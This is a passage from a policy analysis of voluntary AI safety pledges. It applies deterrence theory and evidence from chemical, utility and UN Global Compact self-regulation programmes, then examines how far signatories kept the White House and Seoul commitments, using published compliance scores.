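Patience matters at least as much as danger. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company gains 3 units immediately by breaking a pledge, then loses 1 unit in each period of punishment. With the tariff model's discount factor of 0.95, three periods of punishment are equivalent to losing 2.71 units today and four to losing 3.52, so four are enough to deter the breach.

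If the same company is in a race where the next year decides most of what follows, and its discount factor is 0.6, the first period of punishment counts for 0.6 units, the second for 0.36, and so on. Even endless punishment adds up to a loss of only 1.5 units, so the company breaks its pledge.

| Discount factor | Value today of endless punishment | Periods needed to offset a gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|
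| 0.95 | 19 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 3 | Endless |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | No length is enough |

A company can have a low discount factor without reckless managers if it thinks the race may end soon. Suppose a patient company has a discount factor of 0.95 but believes that in each period there is a one in four chance that the race will end before the next. Its effective discount factor is then about 0.71, which makes endless punishment worth about 2.5 units, too little to deter cheating.

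Two governments that trade with each other can expect to still be trading in twenty years. An AI company may doubt that its rivals will still matter by then, and if it expects to win, it may doubt that anyone could still punish it. This seems to me the most important difference between a tariff treaty and an AI race, and it strengthens the original argument. If deep promises need heavy punishment even between states that expect to keep dealing with each other, they need heavier punishment between companies that may not.

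A heavier penalty could make up for the impatience. At a discount factor of 0.6, a permanent loss of 2 units per period would just offset the gain of 3, but it would be hard to find someone able to impose that loss.

### Can rivals retaliate?

When a government raises a tariff, its trading partner can raise one in return. If an AI company drops a safeguard to release a model sooner, its rivals can drop theirs too or speed up. This takes away some of what the cheater gained, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a future race can support restraint now. But a company that retaliates this way adds to a danger it also faces.

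*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a more targeted penalty. Players can agree in advance to develop safely, and any player that breaks the agreement loses speed, which is the advantage it cheated to gain. A betrayed player that imposes the penalty loses some speed too, but an outside institution such as the European Union can impose it without being in the race. Companies have few obvious lawful ways to slow a rival, so a penalty of this kind would probably have to come from a government.

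Players in that model can also refuse the deal, and nobody then punishes them for being unsafe. The same is true of real pledges, since only a signatory can break one. Raising the penalty for a breach therefore makes signing less attractive, unless refusing also carries a penalty.

Downs and colleagues suggested admitting only members that would rarely need to cheat. This works better for trade than for AI safety, because a country outside a trade agreement can miss out on the lower tariffs, but a company outside a safety agreement is still free to race while the members hold back.

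### The bargain with a government

A government can attach consequences to refusing a voluntary commitment. The White House announced the first promises together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, and the document called the promises "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" (White House).

The companies had much less time than states usually have to negotiate a treaty. According to the fact sheet in AGORA, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and the promises followed in July. No law forced anyone to sign, so the selection problem remains. But a company facing possible regulation may accept a demanding pledge to avoid worse rules, so the threat of regulation can produce deeper promises than free choice would.

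*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) presents a model in which companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for stricter rules. If the voluntary cut is large enough, lobbying is no longer worthwhile. Companies have no need to make the cut if organising takes so much time and money that consumers won't do it anyway, and may not make it if organising takes so little that only a huge cut would prevent lobbying. Companies make voluntary cuts between these extremes.

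Maxwell and colleagues support this with data on seventeen toxic chemicals, whose total emissions in the United States fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992 although the chemicals were unregulated. They use the share of a state's residents who belong to conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and states with a higher share had lower releases. Their statistical method allows for the possibility that pollution leads people to join these groups. Still, strong conservation groups can put pressure on companies in other ways, and the federal government had begun requiring disclosure of toxic emissions in 1987, so the threat of regulation may not fully explain these results.

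In the model, the voluntary cut is binding, for instance because the company has built it into its production technology, so the company cannot undo it once consumers have decided not to lobby. This assumption is hard to carry over to AI because an AI company can cancel a test or rewrite a policy much more easily. If a government gives up on legislation in return for a pledge, the company may later weaken the pledge.

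The threat of regulation, even if it is real, may also produce only shallow pledges. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. If AI works the same way, companies have a reason to want many signatories, but no reason to promise more than it takes to weaken support for strict regulation.

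The White House promises last only until regulation replaces them, so they end if the government carries out its threat to regulate. If the threat fades, the promises continue, but the companies lose one of their main reasons for keeping them.

### Who can change the terms

A Seoul signatory can change its approach without anyone's consent, whereas a state usually needs the other parties' consent to amend a treaty, although it may be able to withdraw. In the text reproduced by AGORA, this freedom covers the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the pause pledge in paragraph IV. On a literal reading, a company could drop that pledge without breaching the commitments if it gave its reasons and still managed its risks effectively another way.

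This matters for the theory because a company that can rewrite a promise has less need to break it. In the worked example, the company could revise the pledge first, then take its 3 units and avoid any penalty that applied only to breaches. To deter that, governments, customers or staff would have to treat some revisions as breaches.

### When a company is hollowed out

The theory also assumes that whoever made the promise will still be there to keep it. Inflection AI, one of the first seven White House signatories, shows how quickly that can change. *The precautionary principle*, its statement on signing in July 2023, described safety as the reason the company was founded. *Our Policy on Frontier Safety*, also from Inflection AI, says the company was recruiting specialists to test its models, including for biosecurity risks, and presents the growth of this work as consistent with the July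 commitments.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's 70 employees, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft agreed to pay about $620 million to license Inflection's models and about $30 million for a waiver of legal rights over the hiring, according to South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection shifted from pursuing superintelligence to making practical products for businesses, according to Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025). But Inflection also signed the Seoul commitments about two months after losing most of its staff.

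None of this was necessarily a breach. Several of the July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, so a company that stops building such models has nothing to test or report under them. It complies much as the former Soviet states complied with pollution treaties when their factories closed.

Microsoft had made the same promises, so the staff moved from one signatory to another. If the buyer had signed nothing, the commitments would no longer have covered the people or the technology. Unlike a company, a state can't hire away most of another state's government in a week.

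### When a government leaves office

A treaty normally binds a state whichever party governs it. The White House promises were also meant to outlast a presidency, since the July text contains no clause about a change of administration. The promises remained on paper after January 2025, but the administration that might have punished a breach had left office, along with its plans for legislation and the officials who had promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities.

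Two governments backed the Seoul commitments, so one election could not remove everyone the companies had made promises to. Britain changed governments in July 2024, and the new government still added signatories in February 2025.

Gan lists the signatories of Trump's September 2026 accord as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All six had already signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or both. Trump still sought new promises, which may mean that a pledge is in practice tied to the administration that secured it, though a new president might also just want an agreement in his own name.

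The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster. Its audits could still reduce the danger by prompting more safety work. In the model, requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on research would lower it to 4.1 percent.

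### Profit and other pressures

In some ways the theory should fit companies better than states. A company's interest in profit is clearer than a state's interests, and a handful of AI companies compete directly for the same customers. Downs and colleagues explain weak penalties by arguing that leaders expect to want to cheat one day, and that explanation also fits companies well. An AI company can foresee falling behind, which is when players in the 2026 race experiment turned to unsafe development, so it has a reason to prefer a pledge it can get out of.

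On the other hand, many more people can put pressure on a company than on a state. Staff can resign, investors can sell, and customers can leave. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models companies that restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott when no regulator is active. Zaelke and Higdon point out in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law* that courts can put a company on probation and jail its officers for breaking the law. A voluntary pledge is not itself a law, though. Zaelke and Higdon also call for more research into what happens inside states and companies, since neither is really a single actor.

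These pressures mainly change the size of the penalty for breaking a pledge, rather than the theory itself. If a broken pledge would make a company's best researchers leave, their departure is part of that penalty, just as a rival's retaliation is. But such pressure may not be dependable. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that organisations with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on promises to regulate themselves. They concluded that self-regulation could not replace traditional enforcement.

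A pledge adds something only if breaking it hurts the company more than the same conduct would have without a promise. Researchers who would resign over any reckless release, even if the company had promised nothing, therefore make the company safer without making its pledge any deeper.

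## What voluntary programmes in other industries achieved

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so similar companies outside it can be a misleading baseline for its members. Comparing the two groups overstates the programme's effect if the companies that joined were already improving, and may understate it if they joined to repair a bad reputation. Scholars have worked on this problem since the 1990s, mostly with environmental programmes, where public emissions data make a comparison possible.

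### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of six codes covering more than 100 management practices, and required all members to adopt them.

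The codes specified which procedures companies should have but not how much they should improve. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases". King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

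King and Lenox tracked 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and worked out how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, so they could compare plants fairly. Members of Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and dirtier than others in the same line of business.

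The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so many members could truthfully report great progress. But members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, though that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study.

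They also found that after 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. One possible reason is that membership made laggards look like everyone else, so activists and regulators may have turned their attention to non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with self-selection more directly, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but should not affect pollution at the plant being studied. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure around a Dow plant in New Jersey may push the whole company towards joining, but it doesn't directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.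 If plants like the one in Louisiana pollute less when their owners join for such reasons, the programme probably caused the reduction.

They found instead that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme, while pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year. The method assumes that what a company learns at one plant doesn't help it reduce pollution at another. If it does help, the method would probably make the programme look better than it was, so this weakness is unlikely to explain the result.

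The size of the increase is less certain. The working paper, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no significant difference on average. Its estimates ran from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. Both versions make a large benefit unlikely, but we can't be sure that Responsible Care made pollution worse.

The programme seems to have done better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership improved safety. Accidents cost the US chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* A company bears much of the cost when its plant explodes, whereas most of the harm from its pollution falls on other people. Companies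 therefore had less to gain from neglecting accident prevention, which could explain why a programme without audits or penalties helped with accidents but not with pollution.

### Early and late joiners

An average can hide large differences between members. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, looked for such differences in the Climate Challenge programme, which the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up in the mid-1990s to limit greenhouse gases. The programme is closer to the AI commitments than Responsible Care is, because the government was a party and the industry wanted to head off regulation. The department said that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each utility chose its own target, reported on it every year, and could leave at any time without penalty.

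Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied 132 large utilities. Sixty-two signed at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 signed later, and 49 never did. They first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, based on factors such as its state's politics, its size and its earlier spending on pollution controls. They then used these probabilities, instead of the utilities' actual choices, to explain each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

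Participants as a whole did not cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants. Early joiners did, but late joiners did not.

They calculate that joining early would have cut an average utility's emissions from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour by 2000. They describe this as a relative decrease of 14.1 percent, apparently a yearly average, since the total fall is about 70 percent. Power stations last for decades, so a cut of that size within five years is hard to believe, though the finding that joining early reduced emissions is more credible.

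Early joiners were under more pressure. They tended to be in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental measures, and they were more often among the biggest sellers in their state. They had also spent more on pollution controls before the programme began. Late joiners had spent even less than the utilities that never joined. By the time the late joiners signed, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

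The same pressure may have led a utility both to join early and to cut its emissions. If so, the estimate overstates the effect of Climate Challenge. Delmas and Montes-Sancho control for state rules on renewable energy and disclosure when they explain emissions, but not for political pressure in general. Late joiners also do not always differ from founders. King and Lenox found little sign that companies joining Responsible Care after 1990 differed from existing members.

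### Doing the cheap part

The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. To join, a company sends a letter from its chief executive. It then has to publish a yearly progress report, which the Compact does not verify. According to Arent Fox's *UN Global Compact Announces Its Expulsion of Business Participants* (2015), the Compact expelled 657 companies in 2014 for failing to report, rather than for breaking the principles.

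The Compact's founders chose this design deliberately. Georg Kell, who ran its office, said in 2010 that the Compact "does not make judgments" and kept the barrier to entry low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others. The managerial school recommended a similar approach, so the Compact is a fair test of that school's advice.

In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, Berliner and Prakash (2014) ran the test using data on about 3,000 US companies from 2000 to 2010. They used three methods to estimate what members would have done without joining. They compared members' changes after joining with non-members' changes over the same years, matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join, and used instrumental variables, the technique behind the Dow example.

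Members of a UN programme did worse than non-members on important human rights and environmental practices that were costly to change, and improved only on more superficial ones. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members were shirking strategically, taking cheap steps that let them enjoy the programme's goodwill. Writing a human rights policy costs much less than replacing a supplier that violates it. A single score that averaged cheap and costly practices could have made these companies look like moderately good members.

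The study covers only American companies, and companies in countries with weaker laws might have more to learn from the Compact. But the United States had an active local network of members, and supporters of the Compact expected companies to learn through such networks.

### What outside audits added

ISO 14001, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, has requirements similar to those of Responsible Care. A facility has to run a system for managing its effects on the environment, but the standard doesn't limit how much it may pollute. The important difference is that an outside auditor has to certify the system.

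Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. In *Covenants with weak swords*, they examined more than 3,000 facilities that US law treats as major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others. To estimate what the certified facilities would have done anyway, they accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

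The "sword" is weak because an auditor can withhold a certificate but can't fine anyone. Even so, a company can't get an ISO 14001 certificate until an outside auditor is satisfied that its system exists and is in use. In the 1990s, a member of Responsible Care could use the programme's name whether or not it had done the work. Customers and regulators therefore learn more from an ISO 14001 certificate than they could from Responsible Care membership then.

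Other research on the standard is less encouraging. Berliner and Prakash cite a study of British facilities in which certification did not improve regulatory performance, and another study that found some evidence that it had no effect on environmental performance. Companies that expect to fail an audit may also never apply, and this selection effect is hard to remove entirely.

Responsible Care later provided a better test of audits when it made outside certification compulsory in 2005, including for companies that had joined when there was no audit to pass. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared members' plants with non-members' before and after the change. Members polluted less than non-members once the audits began, as Berliner and Prakash report. Because the same trade association ran the same programme throughout, this result is easier to credit to the audits than a difference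 between two programmes would be.

Measures other than audits can also work. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme aimed to cut releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33 percent and then by 50 percent. Berliner and Prakash cite research showing that participating companies reduced their toxic emissions more than other companies did. The programme had a numerical goal, and outsiders could check progress against a public register.

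A regulator backed the American nuclear industry's programme. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Twice, the institute passed its assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inspected the member and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who can find out what each company is doing.

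### What this predicts for AI pledges

The White House and Seoul commitments have no monitor and no penalty, like the programmes that achieved little. If AI companies behave like chemical companies and utilities, we can infer little about how careful a company is from its signature alone. We should expect signatories to do better on easy promises than on demanding ones, as in the Global Compact. We should also expect the first seven White House signatories to do better than most later ones, since they included the best-known developers and had the most to lose from regulation.

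The accident study suggests an exception. AI companies may work harder to prevent harms they would suffer themselves, such as theft of their model weights, than harms that would fall mainly on the public. If so, good security would be weaker evidence of cooperation than good testing for biological weapons risks.

The audits in the September 2026 accord could matter more than the rest of its wording, provided the auditors are independent and can see enough. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a safety framework would check much less than one who can examine the tests behind a release.

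However, the analogy with pollution has serious limits, and the biggest is measurement. US law requires chemical plants above a certain size to report how many pounds of each listed substance they release. The plants do the counting themselves, but the quantities are physical. Nobody has a comparable unit for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Researchers can count an AI company's tests and publications, but those are inputs, like the management practices in Responsible Care. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

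Severe harms are also rare. King and Lenox decided not to judge chemical companies by their accidents, because accidents are too rare to show much about a company's performance. The disasters that the Seoul commitments aim to prevent should be even rarer, so a few years without one would not show that the safeguards work.

It is also hard to find AI companies to compare the signatories with. In 1990 about 130 chemical companies belonged to Responsible Care and well over a thousand did not. But most leading AI developers have signed at least one of the two sets of commitments, many of them on the same day. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this pattern is typical of self-regulation in concentrated industries and makes a programme's effects hard to identify.

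The environmental programmes also operated alongside binding law. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, treat voluntary programmes as additions to government standards. A chemical company that ignored Responsible Care still had to obey the Clean Air Act, but in 2023 no comparable American statute governed the safety of frontier models. An AI pledge could therefore add more to what the law required, but a company that ignored its pledge faced fewer legal constraints.

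AI companies may find cooperation easier in one respect, because there are so few of them. King and Lenox list the small number of nuclear operators among the differences that may explain why they succeeded where chemical companies did not. But they also mention that regulation had reduced competition between the nuclear operators, which it has not done for AI companies. Antitrust law limited what the chemical association could do to its members, and it may also limit how far AI companies can punish one another for breaking a promise.

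## How well companies kept the White House commitments

No AI company has to report how it keeps its promises to the White House, so anyone who wants to check must rely on what the companies publish, or ask them. In the most detailed check, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on their public documents. On average the companies earned a little over half the available points, though a missing point doesn't always mean a broken promise.

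### How the study worked

The White House text doesn't define how much a company must do to keep each commitment. Wang and colleagues therefore used the wording of each commitment to write two to seven yes-or-no indicators. The three for protecting model weights are whether the company secures the weights, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to staff who need it.

Wang and colleagues judged 16 companies on 30 indicators, making 480 judgements in all. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers read blog posts, technical papers, model cards and policies, and used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for more. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled its score through what it published. They published the paper in October 2025 but stopped collecting evidence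 on 31 December 2024, so the scores don't cover later models.

For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked only at each company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Phi-4 for Microsoft. This kept the work manageable but could miss careless releases of other models. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. OpenAI's score could not reflect this, because the evidence came from a newspaper and concerned a model other than o1.

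The commitments may also not cover every company's flagship model. The July 2023 text can be read as covering only models that are better than every rival on the day of release. On that reading, a company that did not red-team a weaker flagship would lose points without having broken its promise.

Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6 percent, and all four authors settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people who each gave out about half the points at random would agree about half the time, so this rate is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues call it substantial. They attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

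### The scores

| Company | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 66.7% |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50.0% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 36.7% |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% |

These scores average 52.5 percent. Different versions of the paper give averages from 52 to 54 percent, partly because Palantir and Scale AI each get 11 points in the text but 14 and 12 in the full grid of indicators. Using the grid's scores for these two companies raises the average to 53.3 percent.

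The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged about 43 percent. This broadly matches research on early and late joiners of environmental programmes. Inflection is the exception, since it was among the first seven but scored no higher than the weakest of the September group. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

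The six highest-scoring companies were the only ones that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Membership earned them two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points added 6.7 percentage points to their scores, a small part of their lead of about 35 percentage points over the other companies.

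The scores also vary widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and similar labels | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

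Wang and colleagues give two figures for weight security, 17 percent and 22.9 percent. The difference again comes from Palantir's score. They name Palantir among 11 companies with no points for this commitment, but in the grid it has all three points, on the grounds that it is not a frontier developer. Only the 17 percent figure is consistent with the company scores above.

A company's total also depends on how many indicators the researchers used for each commitment. Public reporting counts three and a half times as much as rewards for finding flaws, although the White House did not rank one above the other. If all eight commitments counted equally, the average would be about 48 percent, and Microsoft would overtake Google.

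### What a point measures

Whether a company earns a point depends on what it did, what it has told the public about what it did, and how the promise is worded. The wording matters because somebody has to decide what the promise requires before judging whether the company has met it.

Wang and colleagues could not inspect conduct directly, so they gave a point when a company's published account of what it did satisfied their reading of the promise. A company could miss a point because it did nothing, did something without publishing it, or described something the scorers thought insufficient. It could also gain a point by describing its conduct too favourably.

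Adobe, for example, missed 19 points. For ten of them, Wang and colleagues reported finding no relevant evidence. For the other nine, they found something related, such as internal red-teaming of Adobe's image generator Firefly, but judged that it fell short. Both kinds of missing point count the same in Adobe's score of 36.7 percent.

### When silence counts as failure

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish evidence of their actions. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have kept the others without publishing any evidence. They still think it is fair to score companies on disclosure, since the companies made their promises publicly and have said they support transparency. They also note that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, which suggests that others could disclose more without making their weights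 easier to steal.

That is a good argument for more openness, but a company that stays silent hasn't necessarily broken its commitment. Companies have a legitimate reason to say little about how they guard their weights, so the 17 percent figure is weak evidence that most of them guard their weights badly.

Some companies gave more information when asked. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories about their progress. It later released the replies, including those from Amazon (2025), Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI.

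Inflection scored zero for weight security in the study. In its January 2025 reply, it said it encrypted its weights and let only authorised staff handle them, after additional background checks. Stability AI got no point for internal red-teaming because the document the scorers found did not distinguish internal from external testing. The company told the Brennan Center it had set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024. If these statements are accurate, both companies might have scored higher just by publishing them a few weeks earlier.

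But nobody verified the replies, and some mix what a company does with what it hopes to do. Inflection, which had lost most of its staff the previous March, wrote that it was "exploring ways" to involve independent experts in evaluating its models. Eighteen months earlier, it had made the first commitment, which called for outside experts to red-team any major release the commitment covered.

Reviewers sometimes miss material that a company has published. In its letter to Inflection, the Brennan Center wrote "No materials found" under the White House commitments, although the company had published a statement about them in July 2023. Wang and colleagues warn that companies often withdraw documents or bury them in their websites, so even a careful search can miss some. They praise Anthropic for keeping a page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken on each, and suggest that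 other companies do the same.

The public reporting commitment is a promise to disclose, so a company that did not publish what it promised has fallen short, at least if the commitment covered the model. The 64 percent average for this commitment is therefore better evidence about compliance than the 17 percent for weight security. It suggests that companies left out about a third of what Wang and colleagues think they promised to publish.

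### Passing by default

The 92 percent for watermarking is also misleading, because eight companies earned all four points for having flagship models that made no audio or images to label. The eight companies whose models did make them averaged about 84 percent, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. Apple was the outlier, with no points. It had said it intended to label AI-generated images, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

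Inflection's scores for watermarking and weight security are almost the reverse of what the company reported. It has a perfect score for watermarking because it was one of the companies that passed by default, although it told the Brennan Center that it had no formal watermarking system. It has a zero for weight security, although it described safeguards in that area.

Another way to handle such cases is to leave them out of the score. In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated companies on a separate set of promises and marked some of these "not applicable" to Arm, which designs computer processors and has little reason to write policies on deceptive content. If Wang and colleagues had left out the watermarking points of the eight companies that passed by default, the overall average would have fallen from 52.5 to about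 49 percent, and Inflection's score from 36.7 to 27 percent.

A company that makes no images cannot break a promise to label them, so giving it a default pass is not strictly a mistake. But this kind of compliance requires no change in behavior, like the superpowers' promises to keep weapons out of places where they had no cost-effective plans to put them. Including default passes in an average makes the companies look more cooperative than they were.

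### Scorers had to supply the standard

The commitment to reward people who find flaws lets companies set up bounties, contests or prizes for their AI systems, or include those systems in an existing bounty programme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so a company needed both for full marks. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each did one and scored 50 percent, although on a literal reading they had done what they promised. Eight of the 16 companies met at least one indicator, so if either had been enough for full marks, the average score for this commitment would have been 50 percent, not 34.

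The researchers had to decide how much detail about red-teaming a company must give to earn points. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones, but got no points because it did not show that the internal exercises covered the right risks or that the external ones were sufficiently organised. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. The researchers may have had good reason to value a structured event over exercises they could not assess, but the scores probably don't rank the five companies by how much outside testing they arranged.

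The scoring also seems uneven on some standards. Cohere said that it limited access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it, but it got no point for limiting access to model weights because its statement was not specifically about weights. Google got that point, although the published explanation mentions only general access controls.

Some promises are so broad that almost any standard for judging them would be arbitrary. For example, the companies promised to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments. Meta said it had kept this promise by publishing material about what its models could and could not do. The researchers disagreed because they counted only information that was not already public, a condition the promise does not include. OpenAI interpreted the promise even more generously. In its reply to the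 Brennan Center, it listed under this promise a day of demonstrations, panel discussions and receptions during the United Nations General Assembly.

Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. As a rule, they rewarded constructive steps even if the company also did things that worked against the promise. They came to doubt whether promises this general mean much.

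### Other checks

In July 2024, a year after the first seven companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked each of them what it had done to meet the commitments. All but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for finding flaws.

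Wang and colleagues say that their results largely agree with Heikkilä's, even though red-teaming was one of the weaker commitments in their study. The choice of companies explains much of this difference. The six that answered Heikkilä earned 12 of 18 possible points for red-teaming, while the other ten earned 5 of 30. The findings on public reporting are harder to reconcile, because the same six earned about 81 percent of the points for it.

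The Brennan Center also asked companies about the White House commitments, but the ratings it published in February 2025 cover only the election promises that 27 companies had made in Munich a year earlier. For *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Center accepted companies' statements without verifying them and gave its lowest rating both for making no progress and for not reporting any. Missing reports accounted for 65.5 percent of these lowest ratings. Only 12 of the companies had answered the Center's letter, so asking companies directly does not solve the problem of nondisclosure.

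Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounty programmes that arguably complied but did not cover jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. If he is right, compliance was high mainly because the promises required so little, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect. Wang and colleagues found middling compliance partly because they took the same promises to require more.

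The two assessments also conflict on a point of fact. Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for expanding the programme to include them. OpenAI could have changed its rules in the second half of 2024, but the document Wang and colleagues cite dates from 2023, so at least one assessment may be wrong.

Meta came closer to an undisputed shortfall on testing whether models can copy themselves. Under the White House commitments, red-teaming must give significant attention to several dangers, including this one. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test for it specifically, though it did test whether its models could hack autonomously, which could be a step towards copying themselves. Because Meta disclosed this itself and the commitment's wording is unusually specific, there is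 less room for dispute. But Meta could still reply that the July 2023 promise covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and that its own were not.

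## How well companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check than the White House ones in one respect. They called for a safety framework by 10 February 2025, and anyone can look up whether a company has published one. But a company can also publish late, leave out the thresholds or the halt rule, or ignore the framework afterwards. The record looks worse at the more demanding levels:

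| What the company did | Count | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 of 20 signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published by March 2025 | 12 of 20, counting a draft | The same twelve, with xAI's still a draft |
| Met every part of the promise in February 2025 | 6 of the original 16 | Six of these eight: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
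| Largely put its framework into practice by June 2026 | 2 of the 7 signatories assessed | Anthropic, Meta |

### Twelve frameworks and two substitutes

The twelve names come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of what the signatories have published. Six companies had published nothing that METR could list: 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which summarised the AI governance practices it already had, and Samsung, which published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

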